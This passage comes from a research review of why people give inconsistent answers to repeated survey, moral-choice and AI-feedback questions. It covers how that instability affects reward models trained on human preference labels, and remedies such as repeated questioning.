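However, the same 65% agreement would appear if everybody had a real leaning and followed it 77% of the time. Interviewing people three times doesn't separate the two accounts, because whenever three two-way answers aren't all the same, exactly two of the three pairs disagree. The average agreement therefore fixes the share of people who give the same answer all three times, at 47.5% under either account. Unchanging leanings would also explain why the first answer predicts the third as well as the second answer does.

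*Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (Achen, 1975) models each answer as a true attitude plus an error caused by vagueness in the question and the response categories. If the attitudes and the errors have equal variance, two answers correlate at only 0.5 even though nobody's attitude has changed. After estimating the errors in Converse's data, Achen attributed nearly all the inconsistency to vague questions. He also found that different kinds of people differed only slightly in how well they understood the questions. He noted that Converse had needed to revise the questions for members of Congress because the simplistic wording made them hard to answer.

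Converse had anticipated part of this reply. He picked out people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview, and found that their answers on it were much steadier, nearly as stable as party loyalty. The question evidently could measure the views of people who already cared about the issue. But different people cared about different issues, and someone with a firm view on foreign aid may have none on housing, so Achen's finding that understanding varied little between kinds of people doesn't rule out non-attitudes.

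In *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, Pierce and Rose (1974) also rejected the claim that only 20–30% of the public had true attitudes, partly because a true attitude can produce different responses at different times.

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, thought Converse's model was too extreme for ordinary issues and "measurement error" was little more than a name for unexplained variation. They proposed that most people hold conflicting considerations, or reasons for favouring one side, on most issues. When asked a question, people call some of these to mind and answer from that sample.

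One of their examples is a man who couldn't decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought most rich people didn't deserve their wealth, but he was also angry about people who claimed welfare and refused to work. He had plenty of opinions, and a clearer question wouldn't have settled which of them should determine his answer.

A simple version of the theory shows how mixed considerations can produce a fairly steady answer. Suppose 70% of the considerations in someone's mind favour Patient A. If they answer from the first one that comes to mind, they choose A 70% of the time and give the same answer twice 58% of the time. If they bring five to mind and follow the majority, they choose A 84% of the time and give the same answer twice 73% of the time. As long as the mix of considerations stays the same, their answers look just like those from a random utility model.

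### What people were thinking when they answered

Zaller and Feldman (1987), *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, reports an earlier survey that tested these ideas. People answered three policy questions by telephone and answered them again about a month later. The questions concerned government services, aid to Black Americans and whether the government should guarantee a good standard of living. A random half of the sample said what came to mind about each side of a question before answering it. The other half answered first and then explained what they had been thinking.

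Almost everyone had something to say. People who spoke before answering made about four substantive comments per issue, and even those who knew least about politics averaged between two and four. Depending on the issue, 61% to 79% of them gave reasons for both sides over the two interviews, though the interviewers invited this by asking about both sides. Still, these comments are evidence against the view that most unstable answers come from people with nothing in mind.

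One schoolteacher wanted more federal spending because education was in crisis. A month later he wanted cuts because government was too big, and he didn't mention education. He seems to have thought about different considerations in the two interviews. Another respondent also switched sides but gave much the same mixture of reasons both times, apparently unable to settle the conflict between them.

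The paper's tables also imply that thinking first makes people's answers less consistent. If people changed their answers mostly because they misread or misspoke, as the reporting-error reading holds, thinking first should make their answers more consistent.

| Issue | Retest agreement when people discussed both sides first | Retest agreement when people answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed standard of living | 77% | 87% |
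| Government services | 77% | 84% |
| Aid to Black Americans | 82% | 90% |

Thinking about both sides may have brought more conflicting reasons to mind. Alternatively, people who explained an answer they had just given may have remembered it better a month later. Either way, brief reflection did not reveal a more stable preference.

Zaller and Feldman found that answers were steadier when people mentioned the same considerations in both interviews. Across the three issues combined, 81% of answers stayed the same among people who repeated no considerations, compared with all 36 answers among people who repeated three or more. But this pattern appeared only among people who gave their reasons after answering. They may have picked reasons to fit their answers, in which case people who gave the same answer twice would naturally repeat their reasons. Participants in Wu's experiment explained choices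 they hadn't made, which shows how easily people can fit reasons to an answer.

The group that spoke first provides better evidence. On two of the three issues, 90–93% of people whose comments pointed consistently in one direction repeated their answer, compared with 68–70% of people whose comments were most mixed or changeable. The pattern was weaker on the third issue, government services.

In both groups, people's answers were also more stable than their comments. Among people who commented before answering, the correlation between the two interviews was 0.46 to 0.63 for answers and 0.29 to 0.53 for the overall direction of comments. We'd expect this if people answer by combining several considerations, though errors in recording and coding the comments would also lower the correlations for comments.

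The survey also gives a rough estimate of misreporting. In about 5% of cases, someone's comments pointed overwhelmingly one way but the recorded answer went the other. Zaller and Feldman concluded that the respondent misspoke or the interviewer wrote down the wrong answer. A 5% error rate in each interview would make two answers differ about 9.5% of the time. That could explain most of the instability among people who answered before commenting, but only around half of it among people who commented before answering.

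### Changing the question

Random errors can make individuals look unstable, but they can't easily move a whole group in one direction. Zaller and Feldman describe a Cold War experiment in which 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States. In another random group, who were first asked about letting American reporters into Russia, 73% were willing. The first question presumably made people think about fairness. Neither fixed preferences with random slips nor answering at random would explain a jump of 36 points, but it makes sense if people construct answers from whatever is on their minds.

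Zaller (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, reports that changing how a question framed an issue changed the pattern of support in only two of four policy areas. If people waver because they think about different considerations each time, supplying the considerations in the question should make their answers steadier. Zaller found only modest support for this, so some of the wavering must have another source.

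Ghafouri and colleagues surveyed judgements of AI behaviour by asking 15 people to rate prompts in two equivalent wordings. Across two pairs of prompts, the average harm score moved by 17.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the change was statistically significant for one pair. But they also report that only two participants (about 13%) moved by 15 points or more on either pair. It is hard to see how both figures could be right, so the survey provides little evidence.

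In the larger analysis of equivalent wordings in PluriHarms, nobody rated the same wording twice, so people might have changed their ratings just as much if the wording had stayed the same. The reactor prompts are an exception, because the group's average rating moved too. To measure the effect of wording, researchers would need to compare these changes with those in a control group that rated the original wording twice.

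### Making one option slightly better

Philosophers use small improvements to distinguish indifference from incomparability. If someone considers two patients equal candidates for a kidney, an extra year of life for Patient A should break the tie. If the person still can't say which patient should get it, they didn't consider the two equal.

This works for a person who makes no errors, but with real answers, random utility can look very much like incomparability. The table below shows a hypothetical person who initially picks each patient half the time. In the random utility column, each extra year of life adds 0.2 to A's Bradley-Terry score. In the last column, the person can't rank the two patients until A gains more than eight extra years.

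| Years added for Patient A | Choices for A: indifference | Choices for A: random utility | Choices for A: incomparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 55% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 73% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 88% | 100% |

Adding a single year to one option would reveal exact indifference at once. But distinguishing random utility from incomparability would take about 780 answers, because the person would choose the improved option 55% of the time under random utility and 50% under incomparability. With five extra years, about 35 answers would be enough. The test is therefore more useful if researchers improve one option in several steps, including some large ones, and look for a range of improvements that don't affect how often the person chooses it.

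Mosteller and Nogee's gambling experiment came close to this. People accepted gambles gradually more often as the prize grew, which fits random utility and counts against sharp indifference, at least for small sums of money. Choices between kidney patients could be different, since comparing years of life with dependents is harder than comparing two amounts of money. Neither kidney study repeated a scenario while improving one patient step by step, so we can't learn from them how common incomparability is.

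### Offering a way out

Another way to test for non-attitudes is to make it easy for people to say they have no opinion. The 1980 election survey that Zaller and Feldman (1992) discuss did this by adding "or haven't you thought about this?" to its questions. About 9% of people were unsure whether the United States should try harder to get along with Russia, and 17% were unsure about government services.

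Across all response categories, only about half of respondents gave the same answer six months later, but many of the changes involved the middle of the scale or the "unsure" option. Among people who took a side in both interviews, 76% took the same side on Russia and 80% on government services. These figures are very close to the typical agreement in modern conjoint surveys.

Letting people say they were unsure therefore didn't remove the instability. Some people without an opinion may still have preferred to take a side, but "unsure" answers weren't stable either. More than half of the people who were unsure in January gave a substantive answer in June. A single response, whether a choice or a "don't know", is therefore weak evidence of whether someone has an attitude.

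In the lottery experiment that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalysed, some participants paid to let a coin choose between two lotteries. Neither simple indifference nor a clear preference for one lottery explains this, because in either case they could have picked a lottery for free. Some apparently wanted to avoid making the choice themselves, or liked having a chance of each option. But deliberate randomising didn't seem to explain the ordinary changes of answer in Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' own experiment.

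### Asking people whether they made a mistake

The most direct test for reporting errors is to show people their contradictory answers and ask which one they would keep. The kidney experiments didn't do this. Their results make accidental selections an unlikely cause of the contradictions, but don't rule out mistakes in reasoning, such as forgetting to consider the waiting time.

Showing people the contradiction may lead them to disown whichever answer the researcher seems to regard as the mistake. Wu's participants were suggestible in a similar way, rarely objecting when the screen listed a rejected answer as their choice. A fair test would present both answers neutrally and let people keep both. It would also show some participants a contradiction they had never made, to measure how many would "correct" it anyway.

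A revision is also a new answer, and the person may construct it from whatever the confrontation brings to mind. Giving the same answer again some weeks later, without a reminder, would be better evidence of a settled preference.

### Sorting 44 inconsistent ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues tried to identify why individuals give inconsistent feedback on AI replies. They took the 44 cases in PRISM in which someone gave clearly different scores to identical replies from the same model, and sorted them into four categories: non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artifacts (such as confusion about the task), and genuine preferences that hadn't fully formed.

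Ghafouri and colleagues classified one annotator's ratings of 10, 50 and 100 for the same greeting as a non-attitude. Another annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a chatbot that declined to say whether Kanye West was a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. When someone gave 47 and then 1 to a chatbot that had only repeated the user's question, the researchers treated the 47 as a sign of careless reading.

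| Subject of the exchange | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed | Artifact | Genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethics and politics | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 25 (57%) | 14 (32%) | 4 (9%) | 1 (2%) |

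As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, these percentages don't measure how common non-attitudes are in AI feedback. The sample included only cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points, so it excluded people with a steady preference as well as people without an opinion who happened to give similar scores.

The researchers also sorted the cases themselves, judging whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about each exchange. They could think of no such preference about a greeting, so they put all 18 routine exchanges in the non-attitude category. They don't report whether a second person would have sorted the cases the same way.

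Ghafouri and colleagues considered the subject, among other things, when choosing a category, so a close match between the two was likely from the start, though they see it as evidence that the categories capture something real. Some changed scores may also reflect the same opinion expressed differently on an unfamiliar scale. One annotator scored a polite reply to a thank-you message 100 and then 50, which could have meant "nothing wrong with it" the first time and "nothing special" the second. If several of the routine exchanges are like this, the 57% is too high.

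Their broader analysis of the PluriHarms dataset gives some reason to doubt that inconsistency is confined to one type of careless annotator. Demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained little or none of the differences in consistency between annotators. Achen found something similar among voters, and here too a person may have firm views about some prompts and none about others.

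### Which readings fit moral choices

The kidney experiments can test the black and white model better than Converse's interviews can, because participants saw each repeated scenario many times. If everyone either had a fixed preference or answered at random, we'd see one group near 100% stability and another near 60%, with few people in between. The table shows how stable participants' answers were on the three controversial scenarios in Boerstler and colleagues' second experiment.

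| Response stability | More life and dependents against waiting time and work | Dependent and longer wait against more life and work | Longer wait and lower weight against more life, dependents and work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 70–79% | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 80–99% | 20 | 25 | 21 |
| 100% | 20 | 15 | 23 |

On each scenario, between 20 and 25 people gave their usual answer at least 80% of the time but not always. Someone tossing a coin would reach 80% only about one time in 85 if shown the scenario twenty times, or one time in nine if shown it ten times, so most of these people must have had a leaning that they didn't always follow. Only about 15% gave their usual answer less than 70% of the time, as someone tossing a coin usually would. They could have been indifferent, unable to compare the patients or without an opinion.

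Reporting error with the same swap rate on every question doesn't fit either, since people almost never changed their answers on the easy scenarios. The swap rate would have to rise sharply on close calls, which would make this explanation almost the same as random utility. Agreement declined modestly over time, so real changes of mind probably account for some of the instability, but most of it was likely there from the start.

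Weak leanings may not explain every change in people's moral judgements. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's trolley-style dilemmas, people who switched sides moved further on average than we would expect if they had been close to neutral. This is more consistent with people seeing strong reasons on both sides and focusing on different ones each time. Some may also have misread the scale, but we can't tell how many from the ratings alone.

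### Which readings fit judgements of AI-written text

Weak preferences and indifference probably explain a larger share of changed answers about AI-written text. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, ties accounted for far more of the mismatches than contradictions did. An annotator who finds two answers acceptable may have no reason to prefer either, but could still have opinions about what makes an answer good and might firmly reject one with a serious error.

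Construction is most plausible when the two answers have different virtues, such as thoroughness and brevity. It would also help explain why Wu's participants could readily justify the answer they had rejected. But people with a settled taste might do the same if they had forgotten which text they chose, so the experiment doesn't show that they had no preference beforehand.

The small-improvement test would be fairly easy to adapt. Researchers could take pairs on which an annotator changes their answer and correct a minor error in one of the texts. If the annotator then picks the corrected text almost every time, the original pair was probably close to a tie. If the choices stay divided even after several clear improvements, the annotator is more likely to be torn between different standards, or not to be judging the texts at all. Researchers could separate those two cases by asking the annotator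 to compare the corrected text with its original, because anyone paying attention should prefer the correction.

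## What do unstable answers do to a model trained on them?

Random changes in people's answers limit how accurately a model can predict those answers and can make preferences look weaker than they are, but they mostly preserve the ranking of the options. The damage is worse when some people make more errors than others, or when the errors are biased in one direction.

### How accurate can a model be?

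Suppose a person gives their usual answer to a question with probability s. Even a perfect model of this person can do no better than predict the usual answer every time, so s is the accuracy ceiling for predicting single answers to that question.

A retest gives us agreement, not s. If the two answers are independent, agreement is s² + (1 − s)², and the difference between the ceiling and agreement is

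s − [s² + (1 − s)²] = (1 − s)(2s − 1)

This is never negative, because s is at least one half. So on every question, and therefore on average, the ceiling is at least as high as agreement.

It also has an upper limit. As we saw when putting the retest results on one scale, differences in steadiness raise average agreement. For a given level of agreement A, average stability is therefore highest when everyone is equally steady on every question, which gives

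A ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

| Retest agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 77% (average of the eight conjoint studies) | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 75% | 85% |
| 68% (small retest of AI-written answers) | 68% | 80% |
| 60% | 60% | 72% |

When people repeat their earlier answer 75% of the time, the highest accuracy a model can reach in predicting their answers is 85% if everyone gives their usual answer to each question 85% of the time. It is only 75% if people always answer half the questions the same way and answer the other half at random. A model with 75% accuracy might already be as accurate as possible, or it might have ten percentage points left to gain. As with Converse's three interviews, asking people a third time doesn't narrow this range, but asking a fourth time does.

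These limits apply to a model that is told who is answering. If a model makes the same prediction for everyone, its accuracy is limited by how often people agree with one another. The InstructGPT contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so the best such model could predict a single contractor's choice between 73% and 84% of the time.

*TripScore* (2025), a project on AI travel planning, includes a calculation of this kind. Annotators chose among three possible verdicts and agreed with each other 71.7% of the time. If they all err equally often and their errors are split evenly between the two wrong verdicts, each annotator gives the correct verdict 83.9% of the time. The tested model agreed with annotators 60.3% of the time, which gives an estimated accuracy of 68.9% after allowing for their errors. Because the calculation assumes equal error rates, the ceiling it gives is the highest in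 the possible range.

The ceiling also depends on what the model has to predict. If someone picks Patient A 85% of the time, nobody can predict a single answer with more than 85% accuracy, but Patient A will win a majority of five answers 97% of the time. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated designs, makes a similar point about panels. On average, 74.1% of a five-person panel sided with its majority, and a model can beat that figure by consistently picking the likely majority choice on pairs where individual designers waver.

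### How errors shrink a preference

If changed answers are reporting errors, as Clayton and colleagues assume, a person's usual answer is their true preference. The swap error τ is then one minus response stability:

τ = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

At 75% agreement, this is about 15%.

Suppose 70% of people really prefer an incumbent politician to a challenger, but each person has a 15% chance of naming the wrong candidate by mistake (a swap error). Incumbent supporters who answer correctly then give 59.5% of all answers, and challenger supporters who answer wrongly give another 4.5%, so measured support is 64%. If support would be 50% without incumbency, the real effect of incumbency is 20 points but the measured effect is 14.

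In general, swap errors multiply every measured effect by 1 − 2τ, where τ is the probability of a swap. This factor equals √(2A − 1), where A is the test-retest agreement rate, so at 75% agreement it is 0.71. A larger survey estimates the shrunken effect more precisely but doesn't restore its size.

The correction reverses these steps:

corrected share = (measured share − τ) / (1 − 2τ)

corrected effect = measured effect / (1 − 2τ)

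Correcting for errors matters most when comparing groups. Suppose an attribute truly shifts choices by 20 points in each of two groups, but retest agreement is 82% in one and 68% in the other. The measured effects would be 16 and 12 points, so the group with steadier answers would appear to care more about the attribute.

Clayton and colleagues corrected thousands of differences between groups in their eight replications for unreliability, estimating reliability separately for each group. The correction enlarged about 82% of the differences, reduced 12% and reversed 5%. In one study, a four-point difference between men and women in their views of immigrants who had previously entered without authorization shrank to half a point. Reliability was often lower among younger, non-white and male respondents.

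The same problem can affect a reward model trained on pooled answers. Suppose half the annotators prefer answer A and choose it 90% of the time, while the other half prefer B and choose it 80% of the time. A receives 55% of the labels, so the model gives it a higher score even though the annotators are evenly split.

Whether this is a mistake depends on why people change their answers. If the second group has weaker preferences, giving it less influence is reasonable. If its members care just as much but misread more often, perhaps because the text isn't in their first language, the model underweights their preferences for no good reason.

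### When the correction makes things worse

The correction assumes that people have a fixed preference to report, that their errors on the two showings are independent, and that the error rate is unrelated to which option they prefer. Error rates can differ between comparisons as long as the last assumption holds on average.

Clayton and colleagues tested whether reliability depends on the options by having people choose between news articles that differed in source and headline. They measured agreement for 48 combinations in two separate samples. Combinations with high agreement in one sample didn't reliably have high agreement in the other (r = 0.23, p = 0.11). Agreement by type of respondent was more consistent between the samples, with a correlation of 0.85.

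This is decent evidence against large differences among those 48 pairs, but can't rule out differences of a few points. Each pair was judged by 50 people in one sample and 100 in the other, so chance alone would move each estimate by about four to six points. The pairs also probably weren't as lopsided as the easy kidney scenarios, where people rarely changed their answers.

Correcting one of those scenarios for a 15% swap error would raise the share of answers favouring the more popular patient from about 99% to 119%, which is impossible. Estimating the error separately for each kind of comparison avoids this, but requires many more repeats.

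When errors cluster at close calls, the correction can also distort an average without producing an impossible number. Suppose 70% of people prefer the incumbent, mostly by a wide margin, and swap their answers 10% of the time. The other 30% slightly prefer the challenger and swap theirs 25% of the time. The errors nearly cancel out, so the survey records 70.5% support for the incumbent. But overall agreement is 76%, which implies a swap error of 14% if everyone has the same error rate, so the correction would raise the estimate to 78%.

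In their supplement, Clayton and colleagues accept that the correction "should be avoided" if people behave as random utility models describe and make no reporting errors. They reject this account for most surveys, partly because people in experiments violate expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice between gambles. But someone can violate that theory and still have valuations that fluctuate from one choice to the next. The kidney results fit fluctuating valuations better than a constant error rate, so they probably shouldn't be corrected this way.

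### Wavering reveals the strength of a preference

Under the Bradley-Terry model, inconsistent answers are the only evidence of how strongly someone prefers one option to another. A person who picks A over B in 14 of 20 trials has a score gap of about 0.8, and one who picks it in 18 has a gap of 2.2. If they pick A all 20 times, the best-fitting gap is infinite, because a larger gap always makes the recorded answers more probable. In practice, developers stop training early or penalize large scores, so these decisions partly determine the size of the gap.

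The choices of a person who never wavers reveal only how they rank the options. If they always choose A over B and B over C, we can't tell whether B is nearly as good as A or nearly as bad as C. When the options have measurable features, a steady person's choices can still reveal exchange rates, such as how many years of life they would trade for one dependent. But we can't tell how large the person's weights on those features are overall, so we can't tell how often they would choose the other way on a close call.

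This interpretation does not hold if answers change because people misreport their preferences at a constant rate. The table compares a person whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with one who has a fixed ranking and answers against it 15% of the time.

| Comparison | Bradley-Terry chooser | Fixed ranking, 15% slips |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 85% |
| B over C | 90% | 85% |
| A over C | 93% | 85% |

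For the first person, the two smaller gaps (0.4 and 2.2) add up to the gap between A and C (2.6). For the second, all three pairs have the same gap of 1.7, because the gap measures how often the person slips rather than how much they care. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the second person's choices would predict too low a rate for the neighbouring pairs (78%) and too high a rate for A over C (92%). Repeating all three comparisons would help distinguish the two explanations.

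A constant rate of slips also shrinks strong preferences the most. With a 15% swap error, no reward gap can exceed 1.7, even between a polite refusal to help with a crime and instructions for committing it. A reward model trained on those labels would score an obvious choice as only moderately clear.

### Wavering and disagreement look the same in single labels

If 100 people each judge the same pair of answers once and 70 choose A, each person might choose A 70% of the time, or 70 people might always choose A and the other 30 always choose B. The Bradley-Terry model gives the same score gap, 0.85, in both cases.

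Asking everyone again distinguishes the two. If everyone chooses A 70% of the time, 58% of people will give the same answer twice. If everyone has a fixed choice, all of them will. Most groups fall somewhere between, and comparing two rates of disagreement shows where:

share of the variation due to wavering = (1 − agreement with oneself) / (1 − agreement with others)

Wavering accounts for all of the variation in answers in the first case and none in the second. On the kidney scenario that split participants almost evenly, two people chosen at random would agree about half the time. Retest agreement on the controversial scenarios was 78–84%, so wavering accounts for about a third to 45% of the variation on the kidney scenario, and differences between people account for the rest.

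The distinction matters to a developer deciding whether to train different models for different users. If everyone chooses A 70% of the time, personal models would all give A, so they would be no better than a single shared model. If 70 of 100 people always choose A and 30 always choose B, a shared model that gives A would give those 30 an answer they always reject, while personal models could satisfy all 100.

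### Predicting unstable participants

Keswani and colleagues tested how well AI models predict the choices of more stable and less stable participants. For each participant, they used the Bradley-Terry formula to train a small neural network that scored each patient. They trained it on 80% of the participant's answers and tested it on the other 20%.

They then compared the four groups they had formed by splitting participants on response stability and model stability. The error rate for people who were unstable on both measures was 16 percentage points higher than for people who were stable on both, and 11 points higher than for people who were unstable on only one. A network that predicted choices directly, without scoring the patients, showed similar differences.

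When GPT-2, a language model, was trained on everyone's answers together, its error rates for the most and least stable groups differed by only five points. But its error rate was higher than the personal models' for every group, so pooling isn't a good remedy. The gap was smaller partly because GPT-2 predicted stable people less well.

Some of the 16-point gap must come from the accuracy ceiling. If the most stable group gave their usual answers 95% of the time and the least stable 82%, even perfect models would differ by 13 points. The rest could come from the models learning less from erratic answers, or from people changing their priorities between the training and test answers. Scoring the predictions against each person's usual answer to the repeated scenarios, instead of single answers, would help separate these causes. Keswani and colleagues don't report that comparison.

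Some gap is also inevitable because of how the groups were defined. People entered the least stable group partly because models fitted to their different sessions disagreed, and such people are hard to predict from their past answers.

Keswani and colleagues also trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. In three of four tests, the models' errors for the least stable group increased significantly with the number of questions since training. A regression in the appendix implies that the error rate for this group rose by about 0.7 to 5.3 points with each tenfold increase in that number, depending on the training session. For models trained on the first session, the increase was 2.8 points for the least stable group and 1.4 for the most stable.

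This pattern could come from changing priorities or from tired participants answering more carelessly in later sessions. Training a model on recent answers would help in the first case but not the second.

### Swapping labels on purpose

Researchers can add errors to a set of human labels and measure the effect, which is easier than removing the instability already there. Wu randomly swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in the Anthropic dataset, so that the rejected answer counted as the preferred one. Wu then trained two reward models on the data, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma with two billion.

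Wu measured the reward margin, the average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers in a separate test set. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the margin for DeBERTa, and swapping 33% halved it for Gemma, but accuracy fell much less.

| Labels swapped at random | Fall in DeBERTa's accuracy | Test pairs ranked differently from the model trained without swaps |
|---|---|---|
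| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The Bradley-Terry formula explains much of the contrast. If 75% of the original labels for a pair would favour the first answer, the formula gives a margin of 1.1. Swapping 16% of labels at random lowers the share to 67% and the margin to 0.7. The margin falls by more than a third, but the first answer still scores higher, so accuracy is unchanged. By the same formula, a perfectly fitted model should lose at least half its margin when 25% of labels are swapped. Gemma didn't lose half until 33% were swapped, so the formula doesn't fully describe how real models respond.

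A smaller margin isn't necessarily harmful. Choosing the best of several answers depends only on how their scores rank. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the scores, because developers usually penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point. But if every score is halved, a developer can compensate by halving the penalty.

Changes in the ranking are more worrying. With 10% of labels swapped, the model ordered 11% of test pairs differently, but its accuracy fell by less than a point, so the reorderings must have corrected nearly as many apparent mistakes as they introduced. Some of them may be ordinary variation between training runs, which mostly affects pairs with nearly equal scores.

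To test how swapped labels affect the answers users receive, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had the reward models choose among them. A reward model trained without swaps judged the results. Its own choices beat a random answer by 0.335 points, an advantage that shrank as the share of swapped labels grew and disappeared at 50%. The reward model trained with 50% swaps still gave its chosen answers higher scores when it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would think selection was improving the answers. That model's ranking also partly followed answer length (rank correlation 0.39).

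The swaps added to the errors already in the dataset, which Wu estimates at 10–15% based on 63% agreement between researchers and annotators. If every disagreement were an error and both groups erred equally often, the swap-error formula would give about 24%. Some of the disagreement presumably reflects differences in taste, so the true figure could be lower.

If researchers and annotators judge alike, the same 63% suggests an accuracy ceiling between 63% and 75%. DeBERTa's accuracy without added swaps was about 67%, so it may not have had much room to improve.

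### Are errors on close calls the most harmful?

Wu also swapped 30% of the labels, chosen by reward margin. Swapping the pairs with the lowest margins nearly destroyed the training signal, while swapping those with the highest margins left it largely intact. For DeBERTa, the low-margin swaps changed the order of 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the high-margin swaps. Since people change their answers most often when the options are close, ordinary instability seems to do far more harm than random errors.

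However, Wu reversed every label in the low-margin group, while real wavering makes labels random. If an annotator is equally likely to choose either answer, about half the labels on such pairs will favour each one, which trains the model to rate the answers about equally. Reversing all the labels instead trains it to prefer the answer that people liked slightly less.

The result is also the opposite of what the Bradley-Terry model predicts. On a close call, perhaps 55% of people favour the first answer, so reversing the labels changes this to 45%. On an easy pair, reversing them might change 95% to 5%, which should make the trained model much less accurate.

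Wu's definition of a hard pair may explain the result. The margins are differences in reward scores, but Wu doesn't specify which model produced them, or whether pairs that the model ranked against their labels counted as low-margin. If such pairs did count, reversing their labels would make them agree with the model's ranking. A fairer test of instability would replace the labels on independently identified close calls with coin tosses, or with second answers from the same annotators.

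### The flipped harm labels

Ghafouri and colleagues analysed PluriHarms and found that dropping the less consistent half of the annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five annotators and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50 on the 100-point scale. They drew first from all the annotators, then from only the more consistent half, and then from only the less consistent half.

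The details in their appendix suggest a smaller effect. The dataset contains 150 prompts (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026, *PluriHarms*). Using only the consistent half of the annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts, or about 11%, and using only the inconsistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

Some of those changes would happen whichever annotators were dropped. Li and colleagues deliberately included many borderline prompts, on which small panels often disagree. If 60% of annotators consider a prompt harmful, two independent panels of five will reach different verdicts 43% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues reduced this problem by drawing many panels for each prompt. However, they don't report how many verdicts would change if they dropped a random half of the annotators instead.

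Li and colleagues also measured inconsistency without repeating questions. They grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy, and measured how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by how much the same person's scores varied across random sets of prompts. A high ratio may mean the annotator is erratic, but it could also come from an annotator who carefully distinguishes mild from serious privacy violations, because Li and colleagues designed the prompts to range from harmless to dangerous.

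The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators lean towards permissive judgements, so their inconsistency isn't symmetric noise. But if the consistency measure partly penalizes careful distinctions, the difference may arise only because people who rate most things as harmful vary their scores less within a theme. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half of the 13.2 points, since that average already includes the consistent annotators.

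### Does noise average out at scale?

The usual defence of single labels is that random errors cancel out in a large dataset. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They had a reward model with 70 billion parameters, in place of human annotators, compare up to 300,000 pairs of AI-written answers. They then trained much smaller reward models on its choices and used the large model to measure how much the selected answers improved.

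The improvement grew roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is a limit on how far the trained model may move from its starting point. Aouad and colleagues also tried adding random errors that followed the Bradley-Terry formula, so most fell on close calls. These changed 33.6% of the labels. The same law still described the results, though reaching a given improvement took more comparisons.

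Swap errors multiply the size of an effect by √(2A − 1), where A is the test-retest agreement rate, so a developer needs roughly 1 / (2A − 1) times as many labels to estimate it equally well. That is twice as many at 75% agreement and nearly three times as many at 68%.

Improvement grows so slowly with M that wasting half the data may reduce it only slightly. Going from 300,000 useful comparisons to 150,000 lowers √(log M) by only 3%. The true loss could be larger because, under the theory, errors can also reduce improvement in other ways. Wu also cites earlier work in which reward models seemed robust when fewer than 30–40% of labels were randomly swapped.

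The defence therefore works fairly well for a general-purpose reward model trained on many people's answers, as long as their errors are independent and don't favour any particular kind of answer. Aouad and colleagues guaranteed both conditions by generating the errors themselves.

When real annotators are unsure, their errors may lean in one direction. Suppose that annotators who can't decide between two answers choose the longer one 60% of the time. With 100 such labels, the margin of error on that figure is about ten points, but with 10,000 it is about one point. Collecting more data would therefore teach the reward model to favour length more reliably. Ghafouri and colleagues argue more generally that responses to wording and context don't cancel out the way random slips do. They acknowledge, though, that nobody yet knows whether filtering out inconsistent annotators produces better reward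 models.

Scale also doesn't help when there are few labels for the thing being learned. A model of one person's moral priorities may be trained on only a few hundred answers, and a rare safety question might be judged by a panel of only five people. If a person's priorities change during data collection, adding answers from before the change will only make the model more confident about priorities the person no longer has.

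## Which ways of asking and training reduce the damage?

Several remedies limit the harm with modest effort, though none makes people's answers consistent when the options are close. Developers can repeat a small share of their questions, choose questions that people can answer firmly, and accept "about equal" as an answer. Training methods that allow for errors help when the errors are random, but a single answer rarely shows whether someone made a mistake or had only a weak preference.

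### Asking the same question again

The simplest remedy is to ask each question three times and keep the majority answer. If a person gives their usual answer with probability s, and the three answers are independent, the majority matches the usual answer with probability s³ + 3s²(1 − s).

| Chance that one answer is the usual one | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
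| 90% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 62% |

Repeating a question helps least on the close calls that cause most of the instability. Someone who leans only 55% towards Patient A would have to answer about 160 times before their majority answer had a 90% chance of matching that leaning. This may not matter much if the person sees the two patients as almost equal, because the "wrong" choice is then only slightly worse by their own standards. It matters more if the person is torn between two strong considerations, because no number of repeats will settle that conflict.

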